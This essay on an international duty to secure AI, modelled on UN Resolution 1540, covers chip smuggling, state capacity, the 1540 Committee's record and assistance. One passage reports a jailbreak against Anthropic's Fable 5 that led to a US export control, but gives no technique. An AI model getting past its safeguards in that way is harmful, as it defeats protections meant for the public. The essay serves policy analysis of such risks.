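The argument for a universal duty is that someone can store or run a dangerous model wherever there is a suitable computer, and that people who want to misuse one will go to the country with the weakest controls, where only that country's law can reach them.

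The claim about storing and running models is nearly right. An ordinary server can store the file, and sixteen H100 chips could run the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, about a million times as much. If Epoch AI's 18% applies to this total, the countries other than the United States and China have about three million, enough for some 190,000 clusters of sixteen.

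There is some evidence that AI developers take their work to more lenient countries. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They reportedly planned to build models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home, avoiding American limits on selling those chips to China. Malaysia's government was checking the reports.

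Chips seem to follow similar routes. In March 2026 American prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, whom they accuse of sending $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but customs records can differ for innocent reasons, such as countries counting goods in transit differently.

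These cases suggest that companies look for the most lenient country among those that have what they need, which are far fewer than all 193 states. None of the people involved went to the least governed country they could find. Malaysia has ports, power, data centres and working courts. Because the cases involve firms avoiding export controls, they provide little evidence about thieves. A gang with a stolen model needs far fewer chips and could choose from many more countries.

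For the most part, only domestic law can reach such individuals, because police cannot make arrests in another country without its consent. Governments have more reach over their own companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examines 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment value, though the paper presents this only as an initial estimate. The US government could order those companies to cut off a customer in Jakarta without asking Indonesia, but a thief could avoid such an order by renting from a non-American operator.

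So the universality argument supports a smaller duty than it first seems to. Every state should be able to act against a person or server in its territory, but the argument gives no reason for a state without data centres to train people to inspect them.

### Whether the suppliers could do it alone

The opposing view is that a few supplier states could control the risk without involving the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the United States and a few partners controlled the chips and the best models, it would matter much less whether a country like Fiji had an AI statute.

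The American restriction on Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the closest this view has come to a test. The two products share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had released it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The department's letter covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside the country. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

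The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect at once. Neither an international body nor 193 parliaments could have acted that quickly.

It was also very imprecise. The government had asked Anthropic to exclude foreigners, but the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

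It isn't clear that the shutdown reduced any danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable found when jailbroken. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. One of these was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has published the weights of earlier models in that series. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and an independent published test would be more convincing. But if the result is right, the United States cut off its own customers from something people could get elsewhere.

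Supplier control may still be useful, because the jailbreak did not unlock what made Mythos unusual. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model. While that remains true, the United States can restrict this ability by restricting one company. How long it remains true depends on how far other models, especially open-weight ones, trail the frontier. They apparently did not trail on the routine work in the jailbreak report. CEPA, a Washington think tank, expected Chinese systems to match Fable's wider abilities within months, many of them with fewer safeguards. A supplier state may therefore be able to delay wide access to a dangerous capability by some months. The delay is not permanent control, but it is useful because it gives software companies time to fix their products.

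Even during those months, the control is imperfect. CEPA notes that China had reportedly gained access to Mythos despite the restrictions. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, although the United States was trying hard to stop them. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

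Using this power may also weaken it, by encouraging other governments to build data centres and models that Washington could not switch off. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, counts some 46 governments putting public money into about 135 projects for national control of AI, and argues that the cutoff gave them another reason to continue. The EU's commissioner for technology called the cutoff "another wake-up call".

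Countries that leave their security to the United States also depend on a power that an American court may take away. Rasser notes that it is unsettled whether American export law covers a foreigner's use of a model that stays on American servers, and one of Anthropic's customers sued over the order on 23 June.

Supplier control weakens once others have an equivalent model, even if nobody has stolen the original. More of the control then has to come from the countries where people run such models.

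### When the weakest state matters most

Economists call something a public good if it benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each owner builds a sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so if the walls have heights x₁, …, xₙ, the island's protection is min(x₁, …, xₙ). He called this a weakest-link good. For a best-shot good, only the largest single effort counts, so the formula is max(x₁, …, xₙ).

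Scott Barrett applied the same distinction to governments in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem because the disease could spread again from any country that still had it. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem because one country could do it for everyone.

AI security includes both kinds of problem. Testing is close to a best-shot good. If one institute develops a reliable test of whether a model helps people make pathogens, other governments can use the results, and mediocre tests from each of 193 states would add little.

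Guarding unpublished weights is close to a weakest-link good, but only among the states where somebody holds a copy. Suppose a developer keeps copies of one model in ten countries, and each copy has a 99% chance of staying safe for a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that no copy leaks is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If poor security in one country reduces its copy's chance to 50%, the overall figure falls to 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 46%. Improving the other nine from 99% to 99.9% raises it only to about 50%, while bringing the weak country up to 99% restores it to 90%. In practice, thieves would look for the weak site, so its security matters even more than this calculation suggests.

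This changes after a theft, because the thief can take the file to any country with suitable chips and needs only one that will leave him alone. Still, each country that becomes able to act leaves him with fewer and more expensive choices, so progress in forty countries is useful even if a hundred others do nothing.

The island analogy doesn't fully apply to states that host AI companies. An island owner with a low wall gets flooded along with everyone else, so he has a good reason to build it higher. A host state may earn money from companies that like its light supervision, while the harm falls on people abroad. Encouragement probably won't be enough for such a state, which seems to be the best argument for making the duty binding. A poor country with no data centres has little to gain from being lax. It lacks money and staff, and richer countries have a selfish reason to help with both.

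### A division of duties

Each state's duties could depend on what happens in its territory. Besides developer and host states, the third relevant group is chip-trading states, through which AI chips pass on their way elsewhere. A country can belong to more than one group. Malaysia hosts data centres and trades chips, and the United States belongs to all three.

| State | Main duties | People it needs at home | Help it can get from others |
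|---|---|---|---|
| Developer state | Set security standards for weights; have models tested before release; require reports of thefts and escapes; warn other states | Testers, security inspectors, incident investigators | Second opinions from other institutes |
| Host state | Register large clusters; make operators identify their customers; inspect sites; cut off a dangerous user | Inspectors with a power of entry, an official who can order a shutdown | Visiting engineers, test results |
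| Chip-trading state | License exports and re-exports; check buyers; compare trade records with its partners | Licensing officers, trained customs staff | Shared tracking systems, lists of suspect buyers |
| Every state, including those above | Make theft and harmful use criminal; preserve evidence; answer foreign requests; prosecute or extradite | A legal drafter, a trained investigator, a prosecutor, a contact point | A model law, a forensic laboratory |

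Only the last row would apply to most countries at first. A government would take on the host state's duties when it approved its first large AI data centre, and it should have an inspector before the building opens. That order is realistic because the investor needs its permission to build anyway, which gives even a small government some bargaining power.

Developer states would have the most expensive duties, and the United States may not be ready for them. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year. The Carnegie Endowment expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, roughly 8,000 times as much.

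The routine work of chip-trading states may be the best value for money. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the $3 billion in chips that Epoch AI's analysis suggests were smuggled through Malaysia. Either the records show only a small part of the trade or the larger estimate is too high, and quite possibly both are true. Malaysia could help settle this by comparing its export records with China's import records, which requires a statistician but no knowledge of chips.

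C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) also recommends stricter checks on the intermediaries who buy and resell chips, and closer cooperation between the American export control office and its partners in Southeast Asia. A customs officer in a transit port cannot know whether a distributor in Hanoi is genuine. Manufacturers have a better chance of finding out, so C4ADS wants them to verify that their chips reach authorised buyers.

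### What neighbours can share

States can pool expertise more easily than they can pool the power to use force. A regional laboratory could examine a seized drive, tell a magistrate that it contains a stolen model and lend an engineer for an inspection, but it ordinarily could not issue a search warrant or make an arrest. Testing, forensics, drafting and advice on licences are therefore good candidates for sharing, but each state needs its own prosecutor, its own courts and someone with the authority to have a server seized.

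The capacity each state needs of its own can be small. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention already requires its parties to keep a 24-hour contact point for urgent requests from abroad, and a state that has one could also use it for requests about stolen models. The country with twelve government lawyers might manage with one of those lawyers, a police officer trained in digital evidence, and a duty rota shared with the cybercrime unit. It would call the regional laboratory when it needed to know what was on a drive.

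Some sharing has begun, mostly led by the United States or China. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that works on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States plans a system for checking the origin of goods such as chips, starting with Panama's ports and customs, and may extend it to other members if the trial succeeds. China has persuaded 29 countries to sign an agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization. A Chinese state academy has also invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing models.

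A small state could reasonably use help from both sides. But each side may offer help in exchange for loyalty and disregard test results from the other. A regional body with a few good engineers could at least compare the two sets of results.

Such a body would also need some compute of its own. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that countries other than the United States and China should pool enough compute to make their rules credible, because otherwise whoever controls the machines can disregard those rules when they matter most. This seems right for testing, since a laboratory with its own cluster can test an open-weight model itself. It would still depend on the developer to test a closed model, although the developer would find it harder to refuse fifteen governments asking together than one.

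### Fairness and the existing hierarchy

A tiered duty is fairer than a uniform one in that the states that profit most from frontier AI would do most of the work. It would also write into law a division that researchers already describe. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that earlier work sorted countries into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

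The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how such a division can become permanent. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no other country can join that group. An AI resolution should define its tiers by activity rather than by lists of countries. If Kenya trained a frontier model, it would become a developer state and take on the duties of one.

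The heavier duties are a low barrier to entry, because a country able to afford frontier training could almost certainly afford a testing institute. The cost and supply of chips keep most countries out. The tiers would do more harm if they determined who may buy those chips or use the best models. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that the June order points towards a system in which different countries receive different versions of the same American models. At the G7 summit that month, the US Commerce Secretary proposed privileged access for "trusted partners", according to CEPA. A government that had to accept security duties and could still suddenly lose access would have reason to feel cheated.

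Excusing poor states from difficult work also has a drawback: a country that never has to test a model may never learn how, and will have to rely on another government's judgment about which models are dangerous. Mishra reports in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* that in September 2025 the UN Secretary-General told the Council that closing the "AI capacity gap" between rich and poor nations was one of his four priorities. The UN's scientific panel says the divide comes from unequal capacity to influence AI's development as well as from unequal access to AI.

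Regional laboratories would help with this if their staff came from the countries they serve. A vote on any shared list of dangerous models would also help. The United States and China are unlikely to give up control of such a list, but they might grant other governments the right to see the test results and challenge an entry.

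## How states have carried out Resolution 1540

Nobody has tried a tiered duty of this kind, but states have lived with a uniform one for more than 22 years. Whether they have carried out Resolution 1540 depends on what one counts:

- Reporting means that a state has told the 1540 Committee what it has done.
- Legal adoption means that the required prohibitions and controls are in its law.
- Application means that officials use the law to inspect stores, refuse licences, stop shipments and prosecute.
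- Effect means that a private group is less likely to get a weapon than it would have been without the resolution.

Reports are easy to count and effects are almost impossible to measure, so most of the official figures are about reports.

### Who has reported

By August 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent a first report, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). The Council had asked for these reports by October 2004, but 155 states had sent one by mid-2008 and 176 by the time of the 2016 review. The committee wrote to the eight states that had not reported in June 2024, met several of them and wrote again in September 2025, but the total was still 185 in March 2026.

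A state that has not submitted one report in two decades, despite letters, meetings and offers of help, either cannot spare anyone to write it or does not care, and counting reports does not show which. A one-page letter also counts the same as a fifty-page survey of national law.

Few states keep their information up to date. Over 21 years, the 185 reporting states had sent the 1540 Committee 539 reports, so each had sent, on average, fewer than two after its first. Only two states sent updates between March 2024 and August 2025. The committee's experts can also find new laws through other sources, such as government websites, but they have to know where to look.

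Other signs of activity are weaker than they first appear. By March 2026, 157 states had named a point of contact, an official who deals with the committee. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes a 2020 survey that reached the contacts of 105 states and got 34 replies. Many who replied had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their own role. They were probably the more active contacts, so the others may well have been less sure of theirs. Only 39 states have sent the committee a voluntary action plan.

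### How the committee fills in its matrix

The implementation matrix, which dates from early 2005, is the main official record of how states have put the resolution into law. The 1540 Committee's experts divide the resolution into small tasks and list the laws or other measures they find for each one, with separate entries for nuclear, chemical and biological items.

*Complementarity of International Instruments in the Field of Biosecurity* shows that the matrix derives eleven tasks from the two clauses on accounting for, securing and physically protecting materials. Four concern accounting for items in production, use, storage and transport, and four concern securing them at the same stages. The other three are physical protection, staff reliability and licensing.

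*Complementarity of International Instruments in the Field of Biosecurity* points out that none of the documents the committee provides to states on its website defines these eleven tasks. The tasks overlap, so a government filling in a report has to guess whether to list some measures once or twice. A locked door on a laboratory store, for example, both secures storage and provides physical protection.

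The division also makes some kinds of progress much more visible than others. Suppose the country with twelve government lawyers passes one act requiring anyone who produces, uses, stores or transports dangerous pathogens to have a licence, vet their staff and keep the material under guard. That act could plausibly fill seven of the eleven biological fields. If the country then spends three years training people to inspect the hospital laboratory, it may not fill another field, though the training would probably do more to prevent a theft.

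The 1540 Committee uses this information in its comprehensive reviews, held in 2009, 2016 and 2022, and in the annual reviews it has produced since 2012 (1540 Committee, 2025). A rise in recorded measures between reviews is only partial evidence of new law, because the experts may have found old statutes they had missed.

According to Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the 2022 review found that states had generally strengthened their prohibitions since 2016, but some still had difficulty because they lacked money, technical expertise, legal frameworks or the ability to implement them. All of these reasons imply that states were unable to comply. That may be accurate, but a committee of fifteen governments that works by consensus is unlikely to write that a member state could comply and has chosen not to.

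In an account of that review, the chair also noted how complex implementation was "across obligations, weapons categories and regions". Some unevenness between weapons categories was predictable, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already required penal laws and has an organisation that presses its members to pass them, while the biological weapons treaty has no comparable body. A strong record on chemical weapons may therefore be due more to the chemical treaty than to Resolution 1540.

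### Why a recorded law does not show enforcement

The matrix's enforcement column records such things as civil and criminal penalties, which are also provisions of law. A country can therefore have an entry there without ever having inspected any cargo.

States can stop applying a law without changing it. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, recall that regulators in several countries postponed many inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic and built up backlogs. A table of statutes would not have shown this, because the statutes did not change. Even in ordinary times, laboratory inspectors have to reconcile inventories, access logs and equipment records from different systems, and Smith and colleagues note that this depends heavily on individual experience. A country's entry in the matrix would not change if its one experienced inspector retired.

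Counting prosecutions would not show whether a state enforces its controls, because a state with none may have had no offences or may not have looked for any. In a small country with no weapons industry, it is quite likely that there were no offences. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know what officials did during the year, such as how many licence applications they refused and how many shipments they checked.

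### What the Peddling Peril Index measures

The most ambitious public attempt to go beyond the matrix comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American non-profit organisation. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024), in *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*, scored 200 countries, territories and other entities on their controls over trade in sensitive goods. They used 104 indicators, covering laws, procedures, international commitments and actions, and information from 2022 and 2023. The indicators fall into five groups:

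| Group of indicators | Share of possible points that all countries together achieved |
|---|---|
| Legislation | 63% |
| International commitment | 58% |
| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 54% |
| Adequacy of enforcement | 42% |
| Ability to prevent the financing of proliferation | 30% |

The average score was 579 out of 1,300. Scores ranged from −188 to 1,083, and 121 of the 200 got less than half the points.

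The number of countries with a full export control law is the most useful figure for judging Resolution 1540. Albright and colleagues found only 76 whose laws were as comprehensive as they wanted, covering both specifically nuclear goods and dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. Morocco was the only country added since the 2021 edition. Almost twenty years after the Council made export controls compulsory, nearly every state had reported, but well under half had such a law. Part of the gap arises because this standard is stricter than the resolution's. The resolution asks for "appropriate" controls, and a country with little relevant trade could defend a shorter law. But that is unlikely to explain why more than a hundred countries lack a full one.

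The gap between legislation and enforcement needs more cautious interpretation because the two percentages come from different checklists. A demanding checklist for enforcement would produce a gap even if every country applied every law it had. The researchers also gave the most weight to enforcement and financing, where countries do worst, so different weights would raise many of the total scores. The index does reliably show that good laws are more common than good evidence that countries apply them.

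States have made some progress. The average score rose by 33 points in two years, and the number of countries above 1,000 points rose from six to twenty. The number with less than a third of the points fell from 80 to 64.

A high score on the index does not guarantee that a state's controls will hold under pressure. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia sought restricted goods through third countries, and governments had to control unfamiliar items at short notice. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023), in *A Strategic Challenge*, used the index to assess 31 countries in connection with this trade and concluded that even those with strong systems had vulnerabilities. Controls on AI would face much the same pressure, because governments would have to list new goods quickly while a determined buyer tried to obtain them.

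### Inability, unwillingness and low priority

The index cannot show why a country scores badly. Developed countries have the highest scores, and countries able to supply sensitive goods score much higher on average than the rest. This pattern would be expected if poverty were the main obstacle, but also if governments ignored a duty that had little to do with their own trade.

*Complying by Denying* (2011), by Douglas Stinnett, Bryan Early and colleagues, compared countries statistically to see whether capacity or willingness better explained how far each had developed its export controls, and found that capacity did. This supports treating many failures as a problem of staff and money, but it is weaker evidence about daily enforcement because the study looked at the development of control systems. Capacity is also hard to isolate. Governments with competent civil services tend to be richer,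 trade more in sensitive goods and hear from US officials more often, and any of these could lead them to adopt controls.

Lack of capacity does not seem to explain Malaysia's delay in carrying out the resolution. A Malaysian company had made centrifuge parts for the Khan network, and this was public before the Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004. Malaysia had competent ministries and large ports, but its parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act only in April 2010, days before the prime minister met President Obama at a nuclear security summit. Drafting such a law and persuading the ministries that care about trade takes time, but probably not six years. The timing suggests that Malaysia could have acted earlier and that the meeting gave it a reason to finish.

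Many governments that fall short may be willing to comply and able to do any one of the required tasks, but have enough people for only a few of them. The Stimson Center argues that countries with little capacity struggle to set priorities because treaties, UN resolutions and export control groups make overlapping demands. The resolution formally gives all its parts equal weight, and the committee's experts may not tell a state how best to implement them. Governments therefore tend to start with whatever they already care about, or whatever someone offers to help with.

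Money and training help a government that cannot comply, and pressure may persuade one that does not want to. A government that gives the duty its lowest priority mainly needs somebody to tell it which two or three measures matter most, but the 1540 Committee's rules prevent its experts from doing so.

Rich countries do not provide a uniform standard either. In *Beyond Economics and Security*, Pryor doubts that even like-minded advanced states run their export controls in the same way. A poor state told to copy "best practice" may reasonably ask which country's practice it should follow.

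### Paper compliance

Paper compliance means adopting the required law without the means or the will to apply it. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock study why governments in poor countries fail to carry out their own policies. Their book *Building State Capability* (2017) explains how paper compliance can go on for decades. They call this "isomorphic mimicry", a term partly borrowed from biology, where a harmless snake can gain protection by looking like a venomous one. A government can likewise gain money and approval by having the laws and offices of a well-run state, whether or not those laws and offices have any effect.

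In a well-known example, Global Integrity, which assesses anti-corruption systems, once gave Uganda's laws 99 points out of 100 but rated their application far lower.

A postal experiment illustrates the difference between having a rule and carrying it out. In *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014), Alberto Chong, Rafael La Porta and colleagues sent ten letters to made-up business addresses in each of 159 countries. International postal rules require countries to return such letters. About 60% came back, taking more than six months on average. The rule was very simple and the same everywhere, and nobody had a political reason to disobey it. Performance still varied widely between countries, and comparing their postal laws would not have predicted how much.

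States can keep copying the form of working institutions without the function because outsiders see the form more easily. The 1540 matrix has this weakness because a law that a lawyer can draft in an afternoon improves a country's entry more than a year of work by a customs officer. A finance minister who wants his country to look better in the matrix can sincerely believe that such a law is a first step.

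Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock describe a second mechanism, "premature load bearing". If reformers give a new office more work than it can manage, its staff may keep up the appearance of doing the work without really doing it. Suppose the twelve-lawyer country copies the European Union's list of dual-use goods, which runs to hundreds of pages, and appoints one licensing officer to apply it. He cannot assess most of the applications, so he approves them all. A list of the twenty items that pass through the port would be more useful, even if it looked less impressive.

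Even an unenforced law has some value. It gives prosecutors an offence to charge if police do catch someone. Banks and shipping companies often obey it because they fear for their reputation. It can also make extradition possible, since courts in many countries will extradite a suspect only if his conduct is a crime in both places. But these benefits are much smaller than those the Council wanted when it asked for "effective" laws.

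Smith and colleagues found that nobody had yet used AI tools to support reporting under Resolution 1540, though governments and research institutes favoured the idea. An AI system could, for example, flag contradictions in a draft or gather information from several ministries, which would help the lawyer who now writes the report alone. But it would also make it easy for a government that has inspected nothing to produce a polished report, and the number of reports would then be an even weaker indication of compliance.

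### A committee that one member can stop

The 1540 Committee, which monitors how states carry out the resolution, also has capacity problems, and they come mostly from its members, the fifteen states on the Security Council. A group of nine experts does much of the committee's technical work, but any one member can block the experts' proposals under a no-objection procedure.

The United States wants to loosen this arrangement. In 2022 it told the other members that no other Council body had to work under "such self-defeating constraints". Russia wants the experts to remain under the committee's strict direction. According to Security Council Report, it warned in March 2024 against turning the committee into an instrument for interfering in states' internal affairs. Similar worries arose in 2004. A government that accepted the resolution on the understanding that nobody would inspect it has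 some reason to object when experts start to suggest what it should do. But the procedure also lets one member keep the experts away from a meeting even when its hosts want them there.

In 2025 the dispute combined with a wider quarrel in the Council over who would chair its committees. Members did not agree on the chairs until 29 May, an unprecedented delay. The 1540 Committee was due to brief the Council in the first quarter but did not do so until 6 August. Its annual programme of work was due in January, but in August the committee was still trying to agree on one. Three of the nine expert posts were vacant.

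The committee continued its work in 2025, taking part in 26 outreach events, compared with 32 the year before. According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) of 19 November, the committee and its experts visited four states to help with action plans. About two months before the briefing, the committee also approved a voluntary technical guide to export controls. The Council had asked it to consider writing a technical guide in 2011, about fourteen years earlier.

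The dispute continued at the November meeting. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) records that Russia again opposed what it saw as attempts to expand the experts' role, while the United States complained that one Council member's opposition had kept the experts from regional meetings.

By March 2026 the situation had improved slightly. The experts had a new coordinator, and members had agreed on a programme of work running to January 2027. But the committee again had no chair, and Britain, its usual vice-chair, had to submit the programme. Three expert posts were still vacant. In Britain's statement to the Council that month, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, MacNaughtan welcomed the agreement but said that consensus "cannot be taken for granted". She also said that objections were still keeping the experts from outreach events.

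The committee's mandate runs until November 2032. Its comprehensive review is due by December 2027, and it has agreed on a method for it. The committee has six experts for 193 states, so each would have to cover about 32 countries, and each country's matrix covers three kinds of weapon. That probably leaves them little time to check whether states apply their laws.

### Has the resolution prevented anything?

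No private group is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon, either before or after the resolution was adopted in 2004. Because such events are rare, their absence since then is weak evidence that the resolution worked. If private groups would have obtained a weapon once every twenty years on average without the resolution, and these events occurred independently, the chance of seeing none in 22 years would be e^(−22/20), or about 33%, even if the resolution had no effect.

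The resolution clearly failed in one case involving chemical weapons. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that Islamic State had used sulphur mustard in the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. The resolution had bound Syria for eleven years by then, but the Syrian government did not control the territory, and passing a law would not have changed that. A duty on governments stops working in territory they don't control, though the resolution may still be useful elsewhere.

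The resolution can be credited with a law only if the state would not have passed it anyway. The chemical treaty already required some of the same laws, the European Union had its own export control rules, and the United States was urging other governments to tighten theirs. Malaysia passed its act in response to several of these pressures.

A fair test of the resolution's effect on national laws would compare duties that were largely new in 2004 with duties that states already had. Controls on brokers, who arrange sales without handling the goods, are a good example of a largely new duty because older treaties barely covered them. The resolution probably deserves some credit if brokering laws spread quickly after 2004 among states that had joined no export control group, and less if they spread only among states that had joined one. This test would not show whether the laws stopped any shipments.

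The best argument that Resolution 1540 has some effect is that trade controls delay weapons programmes. Albright and colleagues argue, from case studies mainly of states such as Iran and North Korea, that these controls have slowed secret programmes, exposed some of them earlier and given diplomats more time. Such states often buy through private companies in places with weak controls, declare a false end user and route the goods and payments through third countries. Requiring states to control private traders can therefore also hinder a government's weapons programme, which may be the resolution's most useful effect.

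The evidence suggests that the resolution got almost every state to report, probably helped many improve their laws, and had a smaller influence, of unknown size, on what officials do. Its effect on the risk itself can only be guessed.

### When the controlled object can be copied

Delay works well against a programme that needs many deliveries. Suppose customs officers catch one illegal shipment in ten, and a secret centrifuge plant needs fifty shipments. The chance that all fifty get through is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. Even weak enforcement will probably reveal the plant, if somebody investigates the shipment that customs officers stop. A thief with a stolen AI model needs only one transfer, and at the same detection rate he succeeds nine times in ten. He can then make more copies without outside supplies.

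The record of Resolution 1540 is therefore a better guide to controlling AI chips than to securing model weights. Chips are needed in large quantities, so a licensing office is useful even if it stops only some shipments. The cases against chip smugglers also involve familiar ways of evading controls, such as false end users and third-country resellers. Weak enforcement does much more damage with weights, because stopping later copies does not make up for missing one.

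The findings about governments apply more easily to AI, because they depend on how ministries behave and very little on what those ministries control. Most states would probably report under an AI resolution, and many would copy a model law within a few years. A monitoring committee's table of national measures could then be mostly full even if no official responded when a developer reported stolen weights on a local server. A committee that spent fourteen years on a voluntary guide also could not keep a list of dangerous models current.

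An AI monitoring body could cheaply supplement the table by copying the experiment with the letters. It could place a harmless file on a rented server in each country, with the hosting company's agreement, and ask the state's contact point to preserve the file and cut off access to it. It would then record how many hours passed before anyone acted. A country could do well without an AI regulator or fail despite having an excellent statute. The founding resolution would have to authorize the experts to run the test without asking the members each time, because under the 1540 Committee's procedure one objection would be enough to stop it.

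## Assistance for states that cannot comply

A state that failed such a test because it had nobody on duty would need help more than criticism. Under Resolution 1540, it could ask the 1540 Committee for help. The committee passes requests to possible donors but has no dedicated fund to meet them.

### How a request reaches a donor

Suppose the country with twelve government lawyers wants its customs officers trained. According to UNICRI (2024), a UN research institute on crime and justice, the country must first choose between two kinds of help. The committee and its experts give "direct support" themselves, mostly with paperwork such as national reports and action plans. For new laws, equipment or training, the state asks for "matchmaking", in which the committee looks for somebody else to provide them.

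A lawyer then fills in a template with the paragraph of the resolution that the request concerns, the request's aim, the exact help wanted and any related help the country has already had. If that is too much work, the country can ask for direct help drafting the request. It can send the request through its mission in New York or include it in a national report or action plan.

The committee publishes requests on its website and forwards them to governments and organisations that have offered help. Its 2010 procedures called for it to do this within a week, according to the International Peace Institute's *Guide to UN Counterterrorism* (2012). The committee revised the procedures again in November 2024 to speed up the process. Once its request has been forwarded, the state waits for a donor to reply.

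The 1540 Committee reported that Botswana, Sierra Leone, Tajikistan, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines asked for help in 2021. Botswana got a reply, and the committee forwarded its request to possible donors with its agreement. That August, Botswana held a two-day online workshop and asked the committee to send experts. A note by the 1540 Committee (2021) describes the workshop as part of a larger project with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) to meet Botswana's requests. Two days of online sessions will not train a customs service, so most of the project's value had to come from its other work.

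Few states use the system. In June 2025 the 1540 Committee counted 33 matchmaking requests from 24 states, and by August eleven states had asked for direct support, according to its *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). New requests come in slowly, with six in 2020 and four in 2021. The committee received no matchmaking requests in 2022, though Madagascar and Sierra Leone asked for support with national events. It received four matchmaking requests in 2024 and five requests for assistance in 2025.

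The committee's briefings do not give the number of requests that donors met. The Stimson Center's *Match or Mismatch* therefore had to study the question for border and export controls by comparing the committee's list of requests with a separate database of assistance projects. A success rate would help a small government decide whether completing the template is worth a week of a lawyer's time.

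By November 2025, 46 states and 20 organisations had offered help, nearly three for every state that had asked to be matched with a provider. But some of these offers may be out of date. In 2024 the 1540 Committee invited every UN member and 39 organisations to update their offers, and by the following August two states and one organisation had done so.

More than a hundred countries lack a full export control law, so the 24 states are also far fewer than those that need help. Some of the others get help elsewhere. The 1540 Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* notes that many states use programmes older than the resolution, such as those of the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies. Other states presumably don't care enough to ask, or don't expect an answer.

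### What matching leaves out

Matching works best when a donor already runs a course that roughly fits the request. It is much worse at providing what a weak state needs every year. UNICRI's examples of help include legal drafting, detection equipment, licensing software and many kinds of training, but not salaries. The country with twelve lawyers could receive the software and a week's training in it, and still have no licensing officer.

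Nobody is responsible for meeting a request if no donor replies. The Council encourages states to pay for projects, including through a UN trust fund for disarmament, but the 1540 Committee's *Funding and Financing of Assistance* confirms that contributions are voluntary. The committee can give direct support only as far as its resources and those contributions allow. If 46 governments each assume that another will take on a dull request from a country of no strategic importance, the request can go unmet even though none of them refused it.

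A dedicated budget would require somebody to decide on each request, though not every request would succeed. It would also let a government hire an inspector knowing there will be money for his wages next year.

### The ozone treaty and its fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has such a budget. The original text gave developing countries ten extra years to comply but did not set up a fund, and China and India stayed out. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

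The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying with the protocol. Suppose a refrigerator factory was going to spend $2 million on new equipment, and equipment that doesn't harm the ozone layer costs $2.6 million. The incremental cost is $600,000, minus anything the factory later saves in running costs. Donors, rather than the factory's country, therefore pay for the global benefit, but they don't pay for modernisation the factory had already planned.

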